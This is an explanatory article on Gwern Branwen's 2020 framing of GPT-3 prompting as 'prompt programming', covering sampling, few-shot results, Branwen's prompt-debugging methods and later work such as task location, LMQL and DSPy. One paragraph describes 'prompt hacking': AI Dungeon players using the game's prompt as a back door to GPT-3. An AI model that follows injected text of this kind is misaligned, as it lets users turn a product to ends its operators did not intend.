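# Gwern's 2020 description of prompting GPT-3 as "prompt programming"

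## GPT-3 and the older ways of getting a language model to do a task

"Prompt programming" means getting new behaviour out of a language model by writing and revising its prompt, the text it starts from, as though the prompt were a computer program. The writer Gwern Branwen proposed the idea in June 2020, in an essay on creative writing with GPT-3, a model that the AI company OpenAI had presented at the end of May. Branwen wrote for readers who already knew how such models produce text and how people had used them until then.

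Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent researcher and writer who started out editing Wikipedia and now publishes long essays on his personal website. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he said the biggest benefit of anonymity is that readers can't categorize him in advance and have to read at least a little before dismissing him. He spent much of 2019 training GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to write poetry, so he knew the older model's behavior well.

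### How a language model produces text

GPT-2 and GPT-3 repeat a single computation, assigning a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues gave the model a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, built with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes and keeps merging pairs that often occur side by side, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. GPT-3 kept the same scheme.

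The probability of a whole text $x$, made of tokens $s_1$ to $s_n$, is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Training runs the model on real text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text. A model with only this training is called a base model. The training doesn't reward it for answering questions or following instructions, so when it does answer a question, it is because an answer was a likely continuation of the text.

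To generate text, software picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to pick the next. This is called sampling, and its main setting is the temperature, $T$. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token.

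A low temperature therefore suits questions with one right answer, while a higher one suits fiction but produces more nonsense. Most GPT-2 users set the temperature to 0.7 for prose, but Branwen's write-up of the 2019 poetry experiments, *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, recommends 0.9 to 1 for verse, because 0.7 produced too many repeated lines. Users could also remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, say 90%.

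The context window, the most text a model can take in at a time, was 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3, which is a few pages of English. The prompt and the model's output both have to fit inside it, and earlier text that no longer fits doesn't affect the next token.

### Finetuning, and what a prompt could do with GPT-2

Before 2020, people who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually finetuned it. They collected examples of the task and trained the model further on them, producing a copy with weights suited to that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Finetuned models did well on many benchmarks, but every new task needed a new dataset, and a model could learn accidental regularities in a narrow dataset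 and then do badly on anything outside it.

Branwen's poetry project is an example of finetuning on a hobbyist's scale. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights. Given the first line of a poem, this model easily drifted into prose. Branwen guessed that a single line gave it too little indication that it was continuing a poem, and that verse made up a tiny part of its training text. So he trained the model further on 117 megabytes of verse from Project Gutenberg, about three million lines, using a consumer graphics card. After an hour or two, it produced broken, vaguely devotional verse. After a night, it produced stanzas about tides and moonlight that held together for a while before it began repeating "With a sorrow never will".

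The improvement surprised the blogger Scott Alexander, who had tried the original model on rhyme and metre without success. He had taken the failure for a fundamental limit, because he thought a system that has never heard a sound could not work out rhythm from strings of letters. In Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry*, he admitted the mistake. The retrained model managed both rhyme and metre, and the original had failed because its training included too little poetry.

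Prompting took fewer resources, but it worked poorly with GPT-2. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but often produced poor ones on technical or esoteric subjects. The text could also change topic for no apparent reason.

Still, Radford and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect prompts to work at all. An ordinary machine-learning system estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$ for one fixed task. A general system would have to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and researchers had often built the task into the architecture or the training algorithm. Language makes this simpler, because one string of words can contain the task, the input and the output. Web pages also contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a news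 story that quotes a politician in French and then gives the English. To predict such pages well, a model has to learn some translation.

Their best-known test of this used "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", which commonly introduces a summary of a long post on internet forums. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, let GPT-2 generate 100 tokens, and took the first three sentences of the output as its summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the overlap with a summary written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with the hint and 15.0 without it, so adding six characters had plainly moved the model towards summarizing. But the summaries were bad. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2 also muddled details, such as how many cars a crash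 involved.

To get GPT-2 to translate, Radford and colleagues put example pairs in the prompt, each an English sentence, an equals sign and its French version, and ended with an English sentence and a bare equals sign. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing words one by one using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. This was remarkable given that the training text held only about 10 megabytes of French, but they judged such performance "still far from use-able".

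### What the GPT-3 paper reported

OpenAI next built GPT-3, which has much the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many weights (175 billion), and trained it on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million weights, to see how size affected performance. They then tested all eight models, without finetuning, on more than two dozen datasets.

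Each test came in three forms. The zero-shot prompt contained a plain-language instruction and no solved examples. The one-shot form added one solved example, and the few-shot form added as many as the context window would hold, typically between 10 and 100. The model's weights stayed the same in all three. Brown and colleagues called this adaptation "in-context learning" and described it as the inner loop of meta-learning, in which a model acquires a broad set of skills during training and then uses the ones that fit the prompt it is reading. They left open whether the model learns a task from scratch from the examples or recognises one from its training, and later researchers took up that question.

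A few-shot prompt is easiest to understand from an actual one. The invented example below follows a format that Brown and colleagues used for LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage:

```
Maria lent her umbrella to Tom. When the rain stopped, Tom gave it back to ____. → Maria
Our dog hates the vet. He hid when I picked up the phone to call the ____. → vet
Ahmed had left his keys at the office, so he could not open the front ____. →
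```

GPT-3 processes all three lines as one text and computes what is likely to follow the last arrow. Each earlier arrow is followed by a single word that completes the sentence, so "door" gets a high probability. The next likely token is a line break. If the software does not stop there, the model may well generate a fourth sentence with a blank, since that also continues the pattern.

The format shows the model that the next word must be the last one. A model that sees only "Tom gave it back to" can't tell this, and "the" or "his" would also be good English. GPT-2 often made this error, and scored 52.7% on the test. Radford and colleagues raised the score to 63.2% by adding a filter in code that removed words unlikely to end a sentence. With GPT-3, examples in the prompt replaced the filter. The few-shot score was 86.4%, against 76.2% for a zero-shot prompt in a different format and 68%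 for the previous record.

Examples did not always help. With just one, GPT-3 scored 72.5% on LAMBADA, worse than with none, and the fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. Brown and colleagues suspected that a model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. They also found that a significant minority of the LAMBADA passages had probably been in the training data, but their analysis indicated that this had a negligible effect on the score.

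The table compares GPT-3 with finetuned models on the GPT-3 paper's three tests of general knowledge, giving the percentage of correct answers. The "closed book" column shows the best finetuned model of the time that, like GPT-3, had to answer from its weights alone. The last column shows a finetuned system that could search a large collection of documents.

| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Finetuned, closed book | Finetuned, with search |
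|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 44.5 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the finetuned closed-book model even without examples in its prompt. On WebQuestions, its score almost tripled between the zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The weights were the same in both cases and the examples answered other questions, so new facts are unlikely to explain the increase. Brown and colleagues suggested that the examples let the model adapt to an unfamiliar style of question or answer. Natural Questions allows a comparison with GPT-2, which had answered 4.1% of them correctly, also with sample questions and answers in its prompt.

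The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew, which Brown and colleagues took as a hint that larger models are better at learning from context. Finetuned models still scored higher on many benchmarks. GPT-3 did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on ANLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, in-context learning also avoids the computation needed to finetune a model. Finetuning requires calculating gradients, which the training software uses to adjust each weight. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the user has to send the examples again with every new question, and they take up room in the context window each time.

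### The API of June 2020

Branwen could retrain GPT-2 at home because OpenAI had released its weights, but OpenAI did not release GPT-3's. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API, a service through which a customer's software sends text to a model on OpenAI's computers and gets text back. OpenAI (2020) said it chose this approach because the service would bring in money, few outsiders could afford to run models this large, and the company could cut off anyone who misused them. Users had to apply for access, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the first stage as a free two-month private beta.

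OpenAI announced the API as a "text in, text out" interface for virtually any task in English. It wrote that users could "program" the API (the quotation marks are OpenAI's) by showing it a few examples, and it also advertised training on a customer's own dataset. Branwen, who had access, found in mid-June that the API did not support finetuning yet.

That left users very little to adjust. Changelog's *OpenAI now has an API* printed a short sample request that specifies the model ("davinci", the largest), the prompt, a temperature of 0.9, a limit of 100 output tokens and a stop at the first line break. OpenAI's web page for trying out the models offered more sampling options, including nucleus sampling, penalties for repetition and a setting that generates several completions and keeps the most likely one. To get something else from GPT-3, a user could change these settings or rewrite the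 prompt.

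## The 2020 essay: writing a prompt as a kind of programming

Branwen took prompt rewriting much further than OpenAI had in its announcement. His essay, "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", consists mostly of poems, parodies and dialogues that GPT-3 generated, with advice on how to get them. He argues that prompting is programming in a few paragraphs near the start and one long footnote.

The essay dates from June and July 2020. Gwern Branwen (2020) tweeted on 18 June about the kinds of puns and parodies that appear in it, and *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a post on the community site MetaFilter, linked to the page on 15 July. Branwen has kept editing the page, which now discusses GPT-4, includes a translation that Google's Gemini made in March 2025, and cites papers from 2021 in some of its advice on prompts. The passages that set out the programming analogy mention nothing later than 2020, so they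 probably belong to the original argument, though their wording may have changed. The key sentence appears on the page in two versions, one describing the prompt as a "program" and the other as "a coding language".

### The argument

Suppose a shop wants software that picks the complaints out of its mail. In ordinary programming, a programmer has to work out the exact steps, such as searching for "refund" or "broken". In deep learning, someone has to supply data that embody the answer, perhaps a few thousand letters the staff have already sorted. With GPT-3, Branwen wrote, the user thinks about how to describe the result. The shop's prompt might contain just the letter and the question "Is this customer complaining?"

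That prompt has no solved examples in it. OpenAI had described programming the API by showing it examples, and Brown and colleagues had mainly emphasized few-shot prompts. Branwen also counted descriptions and plain requests as programs, and found that sometimes "you literally just have to ask for what you want". A prompt could define a new word, which GPT-3 would then use, or include an instruction not to answer nonsense questions.

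Branwen also had a view of what happens inside the model. As GPT-3 processes a prompt, each layer of the network computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Some of these, the attention weights, set how much the computation at one token draws on each earlier token. The weights learned in training stay fixed, while the activations differ with every prompt and disappear afterwards. Branwen described the fixed weights as "a bootstrap or a compiler" and the activations as the real GPT-3. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run. On this analogy, the prompt is the source code, and the fixed weights turn it into a temporary model suited to the task.

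Branwen conjectured that GPT-3, a text predictor, worked this way because its training text contained too many kinds of writing for it to learn each task separately, so training favoured general ways of picking up a task from its context. The essay reports no measurements of GPT-3's activations, and the API didn't give users access to them.

In the footnote, Gwern explains why he liked the name "prompt programming". Iteration is fast because there is no training to wait for and feedback comes within seconds. Like programs, prompts can be buggy or slow, and they need testing and version tracking. Writing them is an art that people can do well or badly. The name is also a reminder not to read too much into a single output, which is "the joint outcome of the prompt, sampling processes, models, and human interpretation", so a bad answer may not be the model's fault.

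Branwen expected prompts to attract hackers, as programs do. Where there is prompt programming, he wrote, "there must be 'prompt hacking'". If GPT-3 follows instructions in its prompt, people can write text that makes it do things nobody intended. His early example was the players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models and put players' words into its own prompt. Some used it as a back door to GPT-3. A commenter in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* had a cyberpunk character sit down at a computer, save a short C program and run it, and the game printed "Hello, world!" This was harmless, but the player had made a storytelling game imitate a computer using only typed text.

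### Why GPT-3 seemed to need less finetuning

Branwen thought that finetuning had served two purposes for GPT-2. It added knowledge, since the model was fairly small and had been trained on little text about most subjects. It also specified the task. Without that, even if GPT-2 had learned a genre of poetry well enough, it could write a few lines, generate the end-of-text token, and start a news article about Donald Trump.

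GPT-3 was trained on much more text than GPT-2, so it didn't need finetuning to learn about subjects well represented on the public web. It also changed genre less often, which Branwen attributed to the broader training data and, he suspected, better in-context learning. He had expected to need finetuning for imitations of his own essays, because GPT-2 had learned nothing about him, but the line "A new essay by Gwern Branwen (gwern.net):" was enough to produce what he called an uncanny likeness.

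Gwern still thought finetuning was useful. It would "indubitably" improve the results, and it made sense for people who had data but no time to work on prompts, or whose prompts had all failed. For poetry, though, he doubted that the gain would be as large as it had been with GPT-2, and he worried that finetuning might remove behaviours he had not yet discovered. The API didn't offer finetuning, so he couldn't check.

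### How Branwen wrote a prompt

Gwern began by asking what human-written document would contain the text he wanted, so that the prompt could look like the start of that document. For poems, he wrote the introduction to an imaginary anthology of ten works by "the latest cutting-edge contemporary poets", followed by a title, "The Universe Is a Glitch", and the word "By". GPT-3 filled in a poet's name, Mike Jonas, and wrote a poem in which a vast machine mind breaks down and shuts itself off. A prompt for a summary in simple language could open with a parent saying, "My second grader asked me what this passage means:".

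It also helps to imagine getting the prompt by email from a stranger, and to consider whether it would look like a joke, spam or a serious question. One user tried to test GPT-3's common sense with a story about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who owns a clean, expensive French cat. GPT-3 continued the story by having the lawyer decide to wear the cat to court. This surprised the user but not Branwen, because the story addressed the reader as "you", like a text adventure, and a typo suggested that its author wasn't being very serious. The story also spent almost as long on the cat as on the problem, and in human writing a detail that gets so much space usually matters.

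When GPT-3 kept producing the wrong kind of text, Branwen wrote the beginning of the answer himself. He needed to do this for parodies of *Harry Potter* in the style of famous authors. GPT-3 would start on them and then slip into one-line reviews of novels, or into fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. After he wrote the first two or three sentences of one parody, GPT-3 finished it and generated dozens more. Branwen reported the discovery in tweets on 18 June, so the technique goes back to his first experiments.

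To debug prompts, Gwern looked at the probabilities the API could return for each token. Low probabilities in the prompt suggested unusual wording, and a drop partway through the output showed where it had gone wrong. He could also see how close GPT-3 had come to a different answer. In a test of parity, where the answer is 0 or 1 depending on whether a count is even or odd, the probabilities of the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added, so GPT-3 had learned nothing from the examples and changing the sampling settings would not have helped.

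Branwen traced most errors to four causes. He checked for these before considering that GPT-3 might be unable to do a task, because a bad sample cannot prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | Long examples soon fill the window and push earlier text out of it | Shorter texts, or a repetitive format such as questions and answers |
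| Bad prompt | The prompt could belong to several kinds of document | Reword it, add examples, or write the start of the answer |
| Tokenization | Tokens hide the letters in a word and the digits in a number | Put spaces between letters and commas in numbers |
| Random sampling | The software picks an unlikely token and the rest of the text follows from it | Lower the temperature, or generate several completions and keep the likeliest |

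He also advised breaking hard problems into steps, for instance as a dialogue, because GPT-3 can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token.

Tokenization limited what prompts could do. GPT-3 got better at anagrams when Branwen put a space between the letters, but nothing he tried got it to rhyme, including spelling out the pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet. He reasoned that if tokenization had removed the sounds of words from the training data, no prompt could restore them.

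### One sum, with and without commas

In a neat piece of debugging in the essay, Branwen tested GPT-3 on a sum from Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence, 34957 plus 70764, which Turing's imaginary respondent gets wrong by 100. Branwen first asked for the sum in a simulated chat with an AI assistant, and GPT-3 answered 71492. He then added commas to the numbers, set the temperature to 0.15, and had the software generate 20 completions and keep the most likely one. This time GPT-3 restated the sum in dollars and answered $105,721, which is correct.

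So he had changed three things at once, and arguably a fourth, since the footnote shows the successful prompt as an equation with no conversation around it.

The commas probably made most of the difference. BPE can split a five-digit number in several ways or treat it as a single token, so the digits of two numbers may not line up. Commas split each number into groups of one to three digits that do line up. Here 957 and 764 make 1,721, and carrying the 1 gives 34 + 70 + 1 = 105. Branwen offered another explanation, that numbers with commas are common in financial writing, where many figures are sums of other figures. The dollar signs in GPT-3's answer fit that idea. Whichever is right, the difference appeared in the model's probabilities, before the software had picked any tokens. GPT-3's answers without commas were all wrong and each had a low probability, and adding commas made both the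 numbers and the answers much more likely. The essay also cites far better evidence than this one sum. Another user, Matt Brockman, tested thousands of examples and found that commas improved GPT-3's arithmetic several-fold, with a further gain from dollar signs.

The low temperature helps only if the right token is already the most probable. If it has a probability of 40% and the next most probable token has 30%, a temperature of 0.15 increases the ratio between them from 1.3 to about 6.8. If a wrong token is the most probable, the same setting makes the mistake more likely.

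Keeping the most likely of 20 completions has a similar weakness, because the software compares probabilities and doesn't check the arithmetic. It also partly duplicates the effect of the low temperature, since many of the 20 completions are likely to be identical at that setting. For questions with one right answer, Branwen advised using either a low temperature with a single completion or a high temperature with 20.

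He would have had to try all eight combinations of the three changes on many sums to separate their effects, and the essay reports no such test. But luck is an unlikely explanation for the correct answer, because the software selected it with no information about whether it was correct. The same weights that had produced 71492 could also produce 105,721.

### The evidence from fiction

Branwen judged the models' fiction by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. With the smallest GPT-2, finetuned on poetry, he typically read a few hundred. With the largest, he read 50 to 100. With GPT-3, once the prompt was working well, he needed about five and perhaps only three, although he had done no finetuning.

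These figures are one reader's estimates. Branwen knew which model had produced each poem and had no fixed standard for a good one. He started counting only once he had a working prompt, which leaves out the effort of finding it. GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from prompting and how much from a better model.

The success rate also depended on the task. On 18 June, Branwen reported that GPT-3 had succeeded in 2 of 22 attempts at Tom Swifties, jokes in which an adverb puns on what Tom has just said. One success was "'She was kind of cute before all that plastic surgery', Tom said cosmetically." He later blamed tokenization for GPT-3's trouble with puns.

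Selection also shaped what readers saw. Branwen mostly left GPT-3's wording alone, but he deleted and regenerated sections he disliked, and he guessed that the published samples were about the best of two on average. Repeated choices add up to much heavier selection. For example, choosing between two versions of each of four stanzas means choosing one of 16 possible poems. Arram Sabeti, another early user, went further in *AI Fan Fiction* (2020). He used a script that built a story a few lines at a time and offered twelve continuations at each step, and if he liked none of them, he asked for twelve more.

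The Glitch poem shows how much the output can vary when the same prompt is run again. When a reader on Reddit praised it, Branwen, posting as gwern, reran the prompt and shared the result. This time the poet was Amanda Johnson, and her flatter poem about endangered species was followed by others about getting a tattoo and ordering at Starbucks. "Give me Jonas any day", he commented. One rerun is weak evidence, but it suggests that the poem in the essay was a lucky result.

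A fairer test of prompting would keep the model fixed and publish every result, and Sabeti's *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) came close. He gave GPT-3 the title and author of an imaginary story and changed only the sentence above them, which introduced an award-winning story in one version and a story from fanfiction.net in another. For each of four versions he published the first five stories, leaving out four outputs that were not stories. As he had expected, the "award winning" prompt produced more polished prose and the fanfiction prompt more spelling and grammar mistakes. Five stories per prompt is a small sample, and Sabeti was judging his own prediction. Still, this is better evidence for the effect of a prompt than Branwen's count of poems, because the model and settings stayed the same throughout.

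### How far a prompt resembles a program

The rules of a programming language determine what a valid program does, whereas the effect of a prompt depends on the model. Branwen warned that prompts don't transfer from one model to another. Even on one model, random sampling can give a different output each time. Small details can also have undocumented effects. A typo can make GPT-3 continue in the style of a bad writer, and a user who asked for "Haiku by Bashō" had to add "translated into English" because Bashō wrote in Japanese.

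Some prompts fail however clearly they express what the user wants. Unlike a compiler, GPT-3 may replace an unusual text with a famous one. Branwen could not get it to write a new version of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" under any settings. Even when he added lines in which the sword bounces off the monster and the monster wins, GPT-3 went back to reciting chunks of the original.

Branwen admitted much of this. He wrote that prompt programming is less like regular programming than like "tacit knowledge", which people gain by practice and can't fully put into words. He also called it "mechanical sympathy", a motor racing phrase for a driver's feel for the car, and compared it to coaching a cat. That makes "program" the better of the page's two descriptions. Like a program, a prompt is a text that somebody writes to get a certain behaviour, tries out and then corrects, whereas "a coding language"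 implies rules that GPT-3 doesn't have.

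## From prompt programming to prompt engineering and software in plain language

By September 2020, developers were building apps around a single good prompt. In *Knock knock; Who's there?*, Benson (2020) explained the method to non-technical readers with an app that recommends sights. The prompt had three lines, each with a city, a colon and a few attractions, and then a fourth with only a city and a colon. The app's code only had to fill in the city on the fourth line. For Madrid, GPT-3 returned "Gran Via, Santiago Bernabeu Stadium, Torre Tagle, La Gran Espanola, Toledo". The format is right, but Torre Tagle is a palace in Lima and Toledo is a different city.

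Benson thought such apps were a first wave, and that the real power would come from finetuning GPT-3 on particular datasets. Others in 2020 also saw prompts as a stopgap. Nick Cammarata wrote that people should program these models by manipulating their hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the computation, and that prompts would have to do until then. One forum user guessed that OpenAI would find a much better interface within a year, but prompts outlasted that forecast. Another user pointed out that hidden layers differ from model to model, so work on them would have to start again with each release. However, a prompt that reads like the start of the right human document should work on any good predictor of human text. Branwen was less hopeful about moving prompts between models.

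### From writing a program to calling a function

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) used Branwen's term for the practice in a research paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They called Branwen's essay the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's capabilities and said their own work built on what Branwen, Sabeti and other users had posted online.

Reynolds and McDonell disagreed with the GPT-3 paper about what the examples in a prompt do. Ten pairs of translated sentences can't teach a model French, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in its weights. They argued that the examples mostly show the model which of its learned tasks to perform, and called this "task location".

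To test the idea, they had GPT-3 translate French into English using OpenAI's prompt format and two of their own. One of theirs had only the label "French:" with the sentence, and the label "English:" below it. The other introduced a "masterful French translator". They used two models from the API, Babbage and Curie, which they took to be the versions with 6.7 and 13 billion weights, though OpenAI hadn't published the sizes. The scores are BLEU, where higher is better.

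| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as OpenAI reported it | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the bare labels with no examples scored 33.3, while OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 27.9. Adding ten examples to the bare labels raised their score by only 0.1, which is the more telling comparison. Adding a single example lowered the score, apparently because GPT-3 treated it as part of a continuing story.

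This was only one task, though, and on Babbage the bare labels scored lower than the ten-example prompt, 23.5 to 25.1. The reruns also scored well below OpenAI's published results, so 27.9 may be too low a baseline. OpenAI's own score with 64 examples, 38.3, is higher than any Reynolds and McDonell got, and API limits kept them from repeating that test. They showed convincingly that OpenAI's zero-shot prompt understated GPT-3's ability, but not that examples are useless.

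Branwen had compared the weights to a compiler, but Reynolds and McDonell wrote that a prompt "calls functions" that the model has already learned. A programmer who needs a sorted list usually types the name of a function that somebody else wrote and gives it the list, rather than writing out the steps of sorting. On this view, "translate" is the name of a function, the French sentence is its input, and the weights are an undocumented library of functions.

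Without a manual, it is easy to call the wrong function. When given "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, GPT-3 often continued with another French sentence, which is plausible because the passage to translate might be longer than one sentence. Reynolds and McDonell therefore advised writing prompts that rule out every continuation except the intended one. Adding the label "English:" after the French sentence does this fairly well.

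Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the role of examples on a much larger scale. They took 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, put 16 solved examples in each prompt, and then replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Across six models, each run in two ways, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, far less than they should have if the models learned the task from the examples. Scores fell more, by 3 to 16 points in most setups, when the example inputs were swapped for unrelated sentences. Using random English words as the answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted answers directly. So the examples mattered mainly because they showed what the inputs and the possible answers look like.

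That is good support for task location, at least for tasks where the model picks from a short list. But random answers only remove information. A harder test is to reverse the answers consistently, so that every positive film review is labelled "negative", and see whether the model adopts the new rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, while larger models could follow the reversed rule. Small models still seem unable to do it. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of reviews, which is close to chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

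A large enough model can therefore learn a new rule from its prompt, even one that contradicts its training, so its prompt can define a function as well as call one.

### Who named prompt engineering

Reynolds and McDonell also used the phrase "prompt engineering", which became the usual name. Several papers credit Branwen with the term. Liu and Chilton (2021), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, wrote that the essay "originally reified" it, or roughly, made it concrete. Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen (2023), in *Prompting AI Art*, wrote that Branwen coined it, but for this they cited only Liu and Chilton, who had not quite claimed that.

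*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that drew on 1,565 papers, instead traced the term to OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then to Reynolds and McDonell. That can't be right either, because Benson's blog post has "GPT-3 Prompt Engineering" in its title and its web address dates it to September 2020.

Branwen's essay is a few months older than the post, but it argues for the name "prompt programming". The evidence that Branwen coined "prompt engineering" is therefore one ambiguous sentence in Liu and Chilton. There is better evidence that Branwen influenced the practice, since Liu and Chilton summarize the essay's argument at some length and apply it to making images.

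### Asking for the steps

Branwen had advised breaking hard problems into steps, and other users were also trying this in 2020. Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted dialogues in which they led GPT-3 through maths problems one step at a time. KaryoKleptid's dialogues were in AI Dungeon.

Reynolds and McDonell, citing Branwen, explained why this might help. If the first token of a model's reply has to be the answer, the model must do all the work in one pass through the network. If it writes down intermediate results first, later tokens can draw on them, much as a person uses scratch paper. Putting the answer last also matters, because a model that has already given an answer will tend to produce reasons for it, whether or not it is right.

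In the 2020 dialogues, a person guided GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell replaced that guidance with a sentence that fits almost any question, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." In their first example, they defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)). GPT-3 wrote out its steps but answered 27 instead of 81. They gave a handful of such examples and no accuracy figures.

The systematic tests came in 2022. Wei and colleagues put worked solutions into few-shot prompts and called the method chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues used the phrase "Let's think step by step" without any examples. Their phrase resembles the one from 2021, but that doesn't show they took it from Reynolds and McDonell or from Branwen.

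### Prompts inside real programs

*Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced LMQL, a programming language for prompting. An LMQL program mixes prompt text with Python-style code, named gaps for the model to fill, and rules about what may go in them.

One of their examples automates a prompt from Reynolds and McDonell, in which the model names an expert on a question and then gives that expert's answer. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues asked GPT-2 who would know the circumference of the earth, it sometimes produced "a physicist" and sometimes "actually Mother Earth herself?" or a long, rambling sentence. Any of these would go straight into the second half of the prompt. In LMQL, the programmer can limit the expert's name to three words. Before the model picks each token, the software rules out any that would break the limit, much like the filter that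 OpenAI's researchers added to GPT-2 for the last-word test.

On a task of finding the odd word out in a list, the LMQL version took 9 lines of code where ordinary Python took 34, and it processed 27% fewer tokens. Accuracy with the open model GPT-J rose only slightly, from 33.3% to 34.5%. The rules guarantee only the form of an answer. In another example, a painter sells eight large pictures at $60 and four small ones at $30, then sells twice as much the next month. LMQL made sure that GPT-J's answer for the second month's sales was a whole number, but the model answered 480 instead of 1,200.

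In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) introduced a system of the same name in which programmers no longer write prompts by hand. They argued that a hand-written prompt may fail with another model, other data or even another input, and they compared writing one to setting a classifier's weights by hand. A DSPy programmer declares the inputs and outputs, for example `question -> answer`, and supplies sample questions and a way to score the results. DSPy's compiler then runs the program on the samples, keeps the runs that scored well, and puts them into the prompt as worked examples. To change models, the programmer compiles the program again.

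With GPT-3.5, this raised the scores of simple programs from 33% to 82% on school maths problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that need facts from several documents. The gains come from adding reasoning steps and retrieval as well as from better prompts, so they don't measure the effect of wording alone. But they suggest that people had been getting much less performance than was possible.

Branwen treated the prompt as source code, whereas in DSPy it is the compiler's output, which the programmer never has to read.

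### What a prompt can compute in principle

There is also a mathematical version of the claim. A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure, formally a Turing machine, produces its value for every allowed input. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that one transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, can compute all such functions given the right prompts. Write $\Gamma$ for the transformer, $\varphi$ for the function and $x$ for the input. The theorem states that there is a single finite $\Gamma$ such that every computable $\varphi$ has a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with

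$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big)=\varphi(x)$$

for every $x$ on which $\varphi$ is defined. The order matters. The transformer comes first and stays the same for all functions, and the prompt stays the same for all inputs.

The proof builds a very simple computer with two tapes of zeros and ones. It has instructions to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current digit is 0 (or 1), and halt. The prompt is a list of these instructions. Qiu and colleagues set the weights of $\Gamma$ by hand so that it carries them out and writes a record of each step, from which it can work out what is on the tapes. Here too the model has to write out its steps, because the theorem would fail without them.

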